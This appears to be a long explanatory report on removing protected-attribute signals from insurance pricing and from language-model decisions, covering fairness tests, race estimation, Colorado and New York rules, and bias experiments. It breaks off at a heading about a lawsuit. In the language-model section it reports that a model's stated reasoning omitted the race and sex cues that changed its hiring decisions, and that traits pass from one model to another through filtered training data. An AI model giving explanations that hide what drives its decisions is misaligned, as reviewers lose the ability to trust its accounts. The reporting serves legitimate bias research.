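Charging builders £600 and other drivers £500 fails all three tests. Drivers in group A pay £580 on average, while drivers in group B pay £520. Among drivers who made no claim last year, those in group A still paid more on average because most of them are builders. Builders in both groups pay £600, although those in group A cost the insurer £200 more than those in group B.

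A price can fail the tests even without a group effect on claims like the £200 one that the insurer is deliberately ignoring. In an example from their 2022 discussion paper, Lindholm and colleagues imagined a customer with two permitted characteristics. The first sets the expected claim, and the second affects only how widely claims vary around it. The protected attribute adds no information about claims once these two are known, but it correlates weakly with the first and strongly with the second. The best-estimate, unawareness and discrimination-free prices are then identical, and nobody is using a proxy.

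This price fails demographic parity because the first characteristic is slightly more common in one group. It fails predictive parity because, among customers who pay the same, the attribute still helps predict how widely their claims vary. To satisfy demographic parity, the insurer would have to charge everyone the same. Another insurer could keep using the first characteristic if it were uncorrelated with the attribute among its own customers. Lindholm and colleagues doubt that a regulator could defend such a difference between companies.

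A price can also satisfy demographic parity while relying on a proxy. In *What is fair?*, Lindholm and colleagues constructed a case with two permitted variables, X₁ and X₂, of which only X₁ affects claims. When the protected attribute is deleted, the model's price is X₁ − X₂, with X₂ serving only as a proxy for the attribute. This price satisfies demographic parity because the two variables are equally correlated with the attribute and their correlations cancel. Averaging the attribute out instead gives a price of 2X₁, which removes the proxy but breaks the parity.

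The tests also conflict with one another. If prices have the same distribution in both groups (demographic parity), and customers who pay the same price have the same average claims whatever their group (predictive parity), then the two groups must have the same average claims overall. So no pricing model can meet both tests when one group's claims average £680 and the other's £420.

A related test, multicalibration, requires only that customers who pay the same premium have the same average claims cost in every group. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) explains that a price generally has to depend on the attribute to pass this test, which conflicts with a ban on using the attribute.

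Several authors conclude that group fairness tests are the wrong standard for premiums. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a 2023 analysis by Baumann and Loi, who judged both demographic parity and equalised odds inappropriate for insurance. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) warns that such tests may unintentionally make some customers subsidise others. That is a good objection if the purpose is to charge people for their own risk, but a weak one against someone who wants the subsidy, for instance because higher premiums keep a disadvantaged group poor.

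### What causal graphs add

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. Suppose the graph shows that belonging to group A affects both a driver's job and the number of crashes, and that the job also affects crashes. For this case, Lindholm and colleagues prove that averaging out gives the expected cost if someone assigned drivers to jobs without regard to group. This interpretation fails if a hidden factor affects both jobs and crashes. Insurers can seldom rule that out, since a car insurer may use more than 50 variables and still know nothing about a driver's health or state of mind.

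A graph helps people decide which routes from group to price are acceptable, though statistics alone cannot settle which are fair. The last £60 of the gap comes through the route from group to job to crashes. Someone may accept this route if they think people in group A chose building work freely, but reject it if they think schools refused to hire them as teachers. Zhang and colleagues mention work by Araiza Iturria and co-authors that separates an attribute's influence along different routes.

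Graphs also help identify harmless correlations. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) considers an insurer that prices by driving record when religion is correlated with crashes but does not cause them. Any price based on the driving record then fails demographic parity but can pass a causal test.

The causal approach sometimes requires using the protected attribute openly. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) gives an example in which aggressive drivers crash more and prefer red cars, while members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. If the insurer deletes race and charges more for red cars, it introduces an unfairness by overcharging members of that race. If it includes race, it can use a simple linear model to determine how much of a driver's preference for red reflects aggression, and charge only for that.

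But the fairer model charges two owners of red cars different prices because of their race. Averaging race out would bring back a single price for red cars, and members of one race would again pay more than their claims cost. An insurer therefore can't satisfy both this causal test and a ban on direct use.

### Matching the method to the reason for the ban

Deletion is usually enough to answer the objection from insult, and it keeps prices more accurate than the stronger methods do. Averaging out fits best if the objection is that one fact about a person should not stand in for another. It also suits Eidelson's view of past injustice. Hellman might want to go further if injustice explains why so many people in group A became builders.

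The argument from patterned inequality supports equal average prices across classes, or at least a partial transfer from one class to another. Solidarity supports a short list of approved variables, like the four in the Affordable Care Act. The argument from control supports either an approved list or deleting particular variables. Averaging sex out of a model would still leave a surcharge for height, which people also can't control, if tall people cost more within each sex.

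Genetic tests are the clearest case where a stronger method could defeat the purpose of a ban. To average out the effect of a harmful gene, an insurer would have to collect test results from many customers, which would give people another reason to avoid testing. A law that forbids insurers to ask for the results, and limits the other variables that could reveal them, gives up more accuracy but protects people's willingness to be tested.

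## Testing whether the signal is gone

An insurer that removes a signal has to check whether the removal worked, and its regulator may want to check too. Car and life insurers generally know a customer's sex but seldom record race, so an insurer or regulator that wants to compare prices by race usually has to estimate race first.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Colorado chose a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. The RAND Corporation developed an earlier version that used only surnames and addresses, and the economist Ioan Voicu added first names in 2018.

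BIFSG starts with the racial make-up of people who share the customer's surname, which the US Census Bureau publishes for common surnames. It multiplies each race's share by how common the customer's first name is among people of that race. It then multiplies by the fraction of that race's national population that lives in the customer's neighbourhood. In symbols,

P(race | names, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(address | race),

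and dividing each result by the total turns the results into probabilities.

This invented example uses only two races to keep the arithmetic short. A customer's first name belongs to 3 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 white people. Her neighbourhood is home to 2 in 100,000 Black Americans and 8 in 100,000 white Americans.

| Step | Black | White | Chance that she is Black |
|---|---|---|---|
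| Start with her surname | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Multiply by 3 and 1 for her first name | 1.2 | 0.6 | 67% |
| Multiply by 2 and 8 for her address | 2.4 | 4.8 | 33% |

The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, names and addresses are unrelated. That would be wrong if, for example, Black people whose names are common among white people were also more likely to live in mostly white areas.

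The method often fails to identify an individual's race. In 2014 Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane, of the consultancy Charles River Associates, tested the version without first names on mortgage data that included each borrower's race. When they counted people as Black only if the method gave a probability of at least 80%, it identified fewer than a quarter of the Black borrowers. A lenders' trade association paid for that study, but Voicu also found that the version without first names performed worst for Black applicants. Adding first names improved the results most for them, although the overall improvement was small.

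Voicu's results were better at the group level. Replacing recorded race with estimated race barely changed the estimated effect of race on mortgage prices and approvals. Whether this holds for insurance depends on how the errors in estimated race relate to the price.

After the insurer of builders and teachers deletes the group from its model, drivers in group A pay £132 more on average than drivers in group B. If an analyst mislabels one driver in five at random, one in five of the drivers labelled A actually belongs to B, so the measured gap shrinks to £79.

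Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose another insurer charges £600 in one neighbourhood and £500 in another of the same size, regardless of the driver's group. Group A makes up 60% of the expensive neighbourhood and 40% of the cheap one, so its members pay £560 on average and everyone else pays £540. An analyst who assigns every driver to the larger group in their neighbourhood will report a gap of £100 instead of £20.

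The analyst could instead use the probabilities as weights, so that a driver with a 60% chance of being in group A counts as 0.6 of a member. This gives the correct gap of £20. But if the insurer also charged members of group A £50 more than their neighbours, the true gap would be £70 and the weighted estimate would be £22, because everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same weight.

### Three ways to test the prices

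Once an analyst has data on the groups, the simplest test is to compare their average prices. Another is to compare the groups' prices among customers with the same accepted risk factors. A third is to check whether a variable's weight changes when the protected attribute is added to a model of claims. The table shows each test applied to the builders-and-teachers insurer, assuming the analyst knows every driver's group.

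| Test | After deleting the group | After averaging it out | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare average prices | A pays £132 more | A pays £60 more | Proxies whose effects on the group cancel out |
| Compare prices within each job | No difference | No difference | Any borrowing by the job itself |
| Compare the charge for the job with what it adds to claims within each group | £220 charged, £100 added | £100 charged, £100 added | A gap that comes from correctly weighted variables |

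Comparing averages flags both insurers, and an analyst who saw only the two gaps could not tell which one was using a proxy.

If we control for job, both insurers pass the test, but only the one that averaged the group out should. The other still charges builders £120 because of who else works as a builder. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of controls, because the analyst accepts each control without questioning it. The comparison is better at finding unequal treatment of people whose recorded facts are the same, as when staff with discretion over prices charge one group more.

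Checking the weight separates the two insurers, but it needs accurate data on group membership. If one group label in five is wrong, adding the group to the claims model lowers the apparent effect of building work from £220 to £188, whereas correct labels would lower it to £100. The analyst would find £32 of borrowing instead of the true £120.

### What Colorado's law forbids

Colorado has tried to make such tests a legal duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, or models that rely on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. External data includes credit scores, locations, purchasing habits and occupation. The act requires the state's insurance commissioner to write rules, one type of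 insurance at a time, on how insurers can show "to the extent practicable" that they have tested for such discrimination. It does not require insurers to ask customers about any of the protected traits.

The act also defines "unfair discrimination" differently than is usual in American insurance law. Its definition covers data that correlates with a protected trait and leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, if that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses.

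An earlier version of the bill was closer to the idea of proxy discrimination. According to Faegre Drinker's *Colo. Bill Restricting Insurers' Use of External Data and Algorithms*, it would have applied when a variable's predictive power came "in substantial part" from its correlation with a protected class. The builders' surcharge would have met that description, since £120 of the £220 comes from such a correlation.

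The answer is less clear under the wording that passed, because the act does not specify which premiums and costs to compare. The insurer could point out that group A as a whole pays less than it costs. A regulator could reply that the surcharge for builders is more than twice what the job adds to the cost.

The act allows a disproportionate impact if losses justify it, but consumer groups described the bill more broadly. The Colorado Consumer Health Initiative's *Consumer Letter in Support for SB21-169* (2021), which urged the governor to sign the bill, argued that it simply asked insurers to test their tools and "prove there is no discriminatory impact".

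### The draft test for life insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance released a draft test for life insurers on 28 September 2023, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). The division's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have required every life insurer that used external data to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, as Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander or white. The act also protects traits such as religion and disability, but the draft did not require insurers to test for them.

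Each year the insurer would compare approval rates and premiums for the other three categories with those for white applicants. It could control for the type of policy, the amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. It would then have to examine individual variables if a difference passed both of these thresholds:

| Outcome | Statistical threshold | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or denial | p-value below 0.05 | 5 percentage points |
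| Premium per $1,000 of cover | p-value below 0.05 | 5% above the average for all policies |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference. The American Academy of Actuaries warned Colorado that p-values depend on sample size and may be unreliable signs of bias. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants. With 200 people in each group, the p-value is about 0.07 and the insurer can stop testing. With 2,000 in each, the same difference is highly significant. The size threshold spares large insurers from investigating trivial differences, but the draft does not address large differences at small insurers.

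The list of controls would also have produced false alarms, because it left out health. If diabetes is more common among Hispanic applicants, they may pay more than white applicants of the same age and sex even when the insurer prices diabetes correctly. The draft's next stage was meant to identify these false alarms.

That stage was a version of the weight test. The insurer would fit a model of its own decisions twice, once with all the variables it used and once with estimated race added. If the weight on any external variable changed, that variable counted as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer had to fix the problem.

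Fitting the model to the insurer's decisions instead of its claims undermines the test. In the example, the job completely determines the price, £660 for builders and £440 for teachers, so adding the group to a model of those prices leaves the weight on building work at £220. The weight drops to £100 only in a model of what drivers cost the insurer. Any insurer that sets every price by formula could pass in the same way if the test model matched the formula, even if much of the weight on its variables came from their correlation with race.

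Harmless variables could also have failed the draft's test. It set no minimum size for a change in weight, and adding estimated race would usually shift some weights a little because a straight-line model fits most real premiums imperfectly. The draft also didn't specify how an insurer should turn BIFSG's probabilities into the yes-or-no race variables that the models required.

In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade body, presented its own version. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) commented on that version in July and said that it supported Colorado's aim overall. The state has adopted neither text.

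### A governance rule without a test

Colorado did adopt a rule on how insurers must supervise their models, which applied to life insurers from November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* extended it to private car insurers and health plans from 15 October 2025. These insurers must keep an inventory of their external data and models, make the board or a board committee responsible, monitor the models' performance over time, and send the state a signed annual report of up to ten pages. They remain responsible for models they buy from other companies.

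The rule covers less than the act does. It requires a system for detecting unfair discrimination based on race, but not on other traits. Its list of external data for car insurers includes credit scores, locations and readings from devices in the car, but not occupation.

For item 11 of the required documents, an insurer must describe the testing it has done under the state's requirements, including the method, the results and any remedy. The state has no such requirements yet, so life insurers asked what to write. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance excused them from item 11 in their reports for December 2024 and December 2025, and said it would expect a description in later ones.

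That expectation no longer holds. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the state reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026, three weeks before the first full reports were due from car and health insurers. The new version waives item 11 for life, car and health insurers until the state adopts a testing rule for their type of insurance. More than five years after the act passed, Colorado's insurers do not have to report whether their models discriminate, though they must document how they govern them.

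The ban still applies, and the commissioner can examine any insurer's models, but the state has no agreed way to tell a breach from an acceptable price.

### New York's letter and the NAIC's pilot

New York, by contrast, relies more on explanation than on thresholds. In July 2024 its Department of Financial Services issued Circular Letter No. 7, which explains how it interprets existing law on external data and AI in underwriting and pricing. Under the letter, an insurer should first check whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect. If it finds one, it should still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet the same business need.

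The letter asks for this only where the insurer knows who belongs to the class or can reasonably infer it by accepted statistical methods. It suggests several measures but sets no passing threshold for any of them. One is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If the approval rates are 84% and 90%, the ratio is 0.93. American employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, so this difference would not trigger one, but Colorado's draft would have required a large insurer to investigate it.

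New York's approach requires more of insurers than Colorado's current rule, because they have to look for disparities now. It also gives them more freedom to choose a measure that suits them. The search for a less discriminatory method could count against the builders' insurer, since charging builders £600 and teachers £500 would narrow the gap. But the insurer could argue that less accurate prices do not meet its business need.

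The NAIC, the state regulators' joint body, is developing a set of questions that any state can use. Twelve states, including Colorado, Connecticut and California but not New York, began a pilot in March 2026. Some used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them to companies separately. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that the resulting document, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

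The draft in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) asks insurers to count their AI systems, describe how they govern them, give details of high-risk models and list the data behind them. It covers generalised linear models, the standard tool of insurance pricing. One question is how the insurer tests a model's outputs for problems such as declining accuracy and unfair discrimination. The draft prescribes no test or threshold, so an insurer could answer with whichever comparison it chose.

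Regulators can at least ask what the insurer did with its results. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, told the working group in August that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence of good governance if it never leads to any changes. He suggested looking for cases where a company had limited a model's use or a person had overruled the model.

Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups criticised the project heavily before the pilot began. The working group planned two rounds of public comment and aimed to consider a final version at the NAIC's autumn meeting. Connecticut may go further on its own. Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that the state had proposed a continuing duty to test.

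### Do outcome tests contradict risk-based pricing?

Insurers' main objection is that an outcome test penalises accurate prices. The builders' insurer would have its largest gap, £260, if its prices matched drivers' costs exactly, and it could close that gap only by charging some drivers more than they cost and others less. Under most state laws, price differences should reflect differences in cost, so an insurer could fail an outcome test by following this general rule.

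Supporters of testing reply that nobody can enforce a ban without it. They are right about bans meant to cover proxies, but not about bans on using race directly, which an examiner can enforce by reading the list of variables in the model. An examiner can't tell from that list that builders are paying £120 because most of them belong to group A. To find that out, someone has to compare the model's weights or prices with data on the group.

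The objection is strongest against a rule that treats any gap in average prices as a violation, and neither state has such a rule. New York uses the gap to decide when an insurer must give an explanation, and Colorado, in its draft, used it to decide when to examine the variables.

The objection is weaker against a weight test based on claims, which lets an insurer charge builders for every crash that building work causes. It still partly applies, because the test would hold the builders' price to £600, less than they cost the insurer on average. An insurer that thinks this is unfair is objecting to the ban on proxies, so a better test would not satisfy it.

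Real results might show how often the two sides conflict, but outsiders will see few of them. Colorado's act makes what insurers submit confidential and keeps it out of private lawsuits. The commissioner may publish figures that do not identify companies, but insurers' figures may not be comparable until the state settles on a test.

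## Language models told to ignore what they can infer

A car insurer that wants its pricing model to ignore sex can at least delete the column that records it. A language model has no such column because it takes in whatever text a user gives it, such as a CV, a medical note or a letter about a claim. That text may reveal a person's race, sex or age through a name, a school, a hobby or a turn of phrase.

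An organisation that wants the model to ignore one of these traits can remove the clues from the text, tell the model to disregard them, train it to do so, or change the numbers inside the model that represent the trait. Researchers have tried all four, mostly on hiring decisions.

### Taking the clues out of the text

Some employers remove names from CVs before a model reads them. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much this hides. They generated 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, with the same qualifications but different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. In one version the applicant might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, and in another they might speak Mandarin and build computers.

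The language models still identified ethnicity and sex very well, with F1 scores of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for sex. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and wrong guesses lower it. Removing the hobbies, volunteering and activities barely changed how well one model, Gemini 3 Flash, recognised ethnicity, but removing the languages as well cut its score from 0.97 to 0.13.

The clues also affected the results, with CVs containing details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men tending to do better across 18 models. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, so an ordinary CV probably reveals less. They also left out jobs that required a particular language. An employer hiring someone to serve Tamil-speaking customers could not delete languages from CVs without losing information about a qualification it needs.

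### Dialect

Software can remove a name from a text more easily than a dialect, which runs through every sentence. People react to dialect too. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) cites a 2006 study of phone calls to home insurers, in which staff asked Black callers about the neighbourhood earlier than they asked white callers.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, looked for the same reaction in 12 language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They gave each model tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like. In the stricter version of the test, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy" and one beginning "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned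 race.

The models linked tweets in African American English to words such as "lazy" and "dirty", and matched their writers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in that dialect and 62.1% of the others. Yet when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4's top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant".

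This gap more likely reflects a stereotype the models picked up from their training text than a true correlation like the one between sex and car insurance claims among young drivers. A tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of a crime, and nobody had fitted these models to a record of verdicts.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. The extra training made the model's open statements about African Americans much more favourable but had no significant effect on how it responded to dialect. A developer who tested only prompts that mentioned race would have thought the model's bias was nearly gone.

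Newer tests still show a reaction to dialect, though its size is uncertain. Abdullah and Orji gave ten models with downloadable weights 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, and measured how likely the models were to apply various descriptions to the speaker. As a description of a possible neighbour, "shady" was 74% more likely after African American English than after the standard version. But the average effects were small, and only modestly larger than those from a trivial change, such as whether the person liked red or blue. Some opposite descriptions also became more likely together. For example, Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The better evidence for a reaction to dialect is that African American English made negative descriptions of a roommate more likely in all ten models.

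Bias also depends on how the user sets the task. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate versions of tweets in two dialects on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between the dialects was larger when a model rated both versions of a tweet together than when it rated them one at a time, by about half for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who tests a model on single applications could therefore underestimate its bias when it compares applicants for a shortlist.

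### Telling the model to disregard a trait

The easiest way to stop a language model from using a signal is to instruct it not to. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an early test of such instructions in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They wrote 70 yes-or-no questions about whether to do something for a person, such as pay an insurance claim or grant a visa, and varied the person's age, race and sex. Without such instructions, Claude 2.0 was more likely to say yes for women and for people who were not white, and less likely to say yes for people over 60.

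One instruction told the model that the profile included protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, that using them was illegal, and that it should imagine the profile without them. This cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance of a yes to about 54%. A score of 1 would raise it to 73%.

The questions had no right answers, so Tamkin and colleagues could not measure any loss of accuracy. Instead, they measured how closely the new decisions followed the old ones and found a correlation of about 0.92. That rules out the crudest way to pass the test, giving everyone the same answer, but does not show whether the decisions were good.

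In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work in more realistic prompts. They gave models real CVs, changed only the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In simple prompts, the instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

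The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small's gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (In that last test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude model, because it rejected almost everyone.)

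All the clear gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The phrases praising diversity on Meta's careers page might have explained this, but deleting them made little difference.

The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or sex for any of them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that shift a model's decisions without appearing in its explanations, and the search also found some in hiring. A reviewer who reads only the explanations could miss such a bias, but rerunning the model with a different name would reveal it.

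### Training the model to disregard it

If instructions are fragile, a developer can try training the model to ignore what it infers. Kondapally and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to give a tweet in African American English the same ratings it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between its ratings of the two versions narrowed on about half of the 12 traits but widened on others, including rudeness and aggression. When it rated both versions together, the gap narrowed on four traits and widened on eight. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied more from run to run.

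Commercial models have changed much more over time, at least in how they react to names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. The researchers did not tell the models to avoid bias. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose applicants with typically white names 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured typically Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap.

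Gao and colleagues think changes in training explain the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare versions of a model with and without the newer training. A model that favors the Black applicant when two applicants differ only in name is still using race, so the reversed gap is not suppression. One of the newest models, GPT-5.4-mini, came closest to ignoring the name on both tests, with gaps of about 0.1 points for race and sex.

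### Editing the numbers inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If they average the points for texts about men and the points for texts about women, then draw a line through the two averages, a text's position along that line tends to show whether it is about a man or a woman.

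Karvonen and Marks used such lines to suppress race and sex. Suppose texts about men average 3 on the line and texts about women average 1. The edit moves every text to 2, the midpoint, without changing its position in any other direction. They made this change at every word and every layer of the model.

In the realistic hiring prompts, the edit usually brought the gaps below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. It also reduced the advantage that models gave to CVs listing Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, though it was not built from that clue. The researchers had found the lines using made-up decision questions that mostly stated or implied race and sex directly.

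The edit lowered the four models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general ability, by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. A cruder edit, which moved every text to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses someone else's closed model over the internet would have to ask the developer to make the edit.

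A stricter aim, called linear concept erasure, is to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the trait. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. As Karvonen and Marks explain, the LEACE method achieves this erasure by making the groups' average activations identical. But a more flexible program may still recover the trait. For example, if an activation is 0 for half the men, 4 for the other half, and 2 for all the women, both groups average 2, but a program can tell the sexes apart by checking whether the activation is 2.

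Someone who claims to have erased a trait should therefore test whether another program can find it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains a new classifier to recover the trait from the edited numbers, which measures how much of the signal is left. It also trains one to do the original task, to measure how much the erasure hurt performance. Even if the first classifier fails to recover the trait, a stronger one might succeed.

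Karvonen and Marks had the more modest aim of stopping race and sex from affecting decisions, rather than removing those concepts from the model. For many purposes that is the better aim, because a model sometimes needs information about differences between groups.

### When ignoring a difference is the mistake

A synagogue that is hiring a director may limit its search to Jewish applicants. A model that has learned never to distinguish between religions will get this wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a test of 16,000 questions, in eight parts of 2,000 each, to measure such mistakes. The right answer treats two groups differently in half the questions and the same in the other half.

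Four parts are about facts, such as American law or which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are about values, such as whether someone should try to recruit more Black management analysts. People disagree about the questions on values, and Wang and colleagues suggest that users choose the parts that fit their purposes.

Each model gets two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the "different" questions that the model gets right. Contextual awareness is the number of those right answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of "same" questions where the model wrongly treated the groups differently. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 "different" questions right and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the "same" questions. It scores 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, for contextual awareness. If an instruction makes the model more cautious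 and those counts fall to 300 and 50, its difference awareness halves to 0.3 but its contextual awareness rises to 0.86, so anyone who looked only at contextual awareness would think the model had improved.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, had nearly perfect scores on older fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on either new measure. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

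The researchers then added instructions against bias, including one from the study by Tamkin and colleagues. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, even on questions of fact. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The main exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but also led models to treat groups differently when they should not have.

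Newer models have a similar weakness, but it may be partly habit. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the questions about values to ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna. They first asked each model whether group membership should matter in the situation, then asked for an answer. This method produced higher difference awareness than four others in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The researchers conclude that models can often recognise a relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. The method does not fully solve the problem, since giving a model the correct answer to the first question did not always improve its answer to the second.

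### Keeping the signal out of the training data

Filtering the text a model learns from may not prevent these problems. Hofmann and colleagues point out that filters already remove much openly racist text, but that nobody screens for subtler racism. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters also disproportionately discard text in African American English, which makes up at most 0.18% of documents in major training datasets.

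Of the four varieties that Abdullah and Orji tested, African American English was the hardest for the models to predict, followed by Nigerian Pidgin. The models also described these two the most negatively. Four varieties are too few to establish a cause, but less exposure to a dialect does not seem to make a model neutral about it or its speakers.

An experiment on what Cloud and co-authors (2025) called subliminal learning suggests that a trait can survive even a very strict filter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves an animal, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the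 teacher's.

The effect depends heavily on how the researchers train and question the student. Nief and colleagues mostly used low-rank adaptation, a common method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. With a medium-sized add-on, the rate rose to 50.4%, but with the largest, it was 10.3%. The rate for the medium-sized add-on fell to 12.9% when the researchers questioned the student without the standard opening instruction it had seen during training. When they trained the whole model instead of an add-on, the effect disappeared.

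Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that subliminal learning was usually absent when they trained the whole model. But it could return if they penalised the model for changing too much, a common precaution that one might expect to help. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a stronger way to give the teacher a bias, and that bias transfers to the student without low-rank adaptation, so training the whole model does not rule out subliminal learning.

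None of these experiments concerned race or sex, and a fondness for wolves does not help predict anything about people. But the experiments are relevant to a company that trains its own model on another model's answers, because checking each answer for offensive content may not prevent the second model from picking up a bias in the first.

### How far the insurance comparison goes

Deleting a name from a CV has the same flaw as deleting the group from the model that priced builders and teachers, because the remaining information partly reveals what was deleted. Insurers have remedies for this that do not transfer easily to language models.

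One approach is a list of permitted inputs, like the four in the Affordable Care Act. An employer could limit applicants to a form with a few fixed fields, but it would then have little need for a language model. Another approach is to set a rule for each use, as when EU insurers ignore sex in their quotes but not in their reserves for future claims. If an insurer used one language model for both jobs and told it always to ignore sex, its reserve estimates would be less accurate. The insurer would need to write and test separate instructions for each job.

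The largest difference is that insurers can check their prices against claims. Claims records made it possible to tell that builders were paying too much because of their job, and insurers also need such records to average the group out of the price. A general language model answers questions about tenants, visas and job applicants, and often nobody records what later happened to those people. Swapping names shows whether a trait changes the answer, but not whether the answer was accurate. An insurer can still use the older methods when a model has one narrow task with a recorded outcome, such as predicting the cost of a claim from an adjuster's notes.

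Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* proposes a legal test based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about another. If a system's classifications reveal too much about people's race or sex, the law would presume that the system discriminates. The test requires no list of inputs or record of outcomes. It would suit language models because it examines only their outputs.

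The example of the builders and teachers shows a weakness in the idea, because the mutual information doesn't depend on how much the two prices differ. Before anyone sees a driver's price, there is an even chance that the driver is in group A, an uncertainty of 1 bit. Anyone who sees the price can infer the driver's job, which reduces the uncertainty to about 0.72 bits, so the mutual information between price and group is 0.28 bits. It is the same whether builders pay £220 more than teachers or, after the insurer averages the group out, £100 more, and it would be the same if they paid £1 more.

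## Telling justified suppression from sabotage

Since December 2025, the US federal government has argued that some state laws against discrimination make AI companies suppress the truth. That month, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how its power over deceptive business conduct applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. A lawsuit and a proposed policy statement followed in 2026, both aimed mainly at Colorado.

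### The lawsuit over Colorado's AI law

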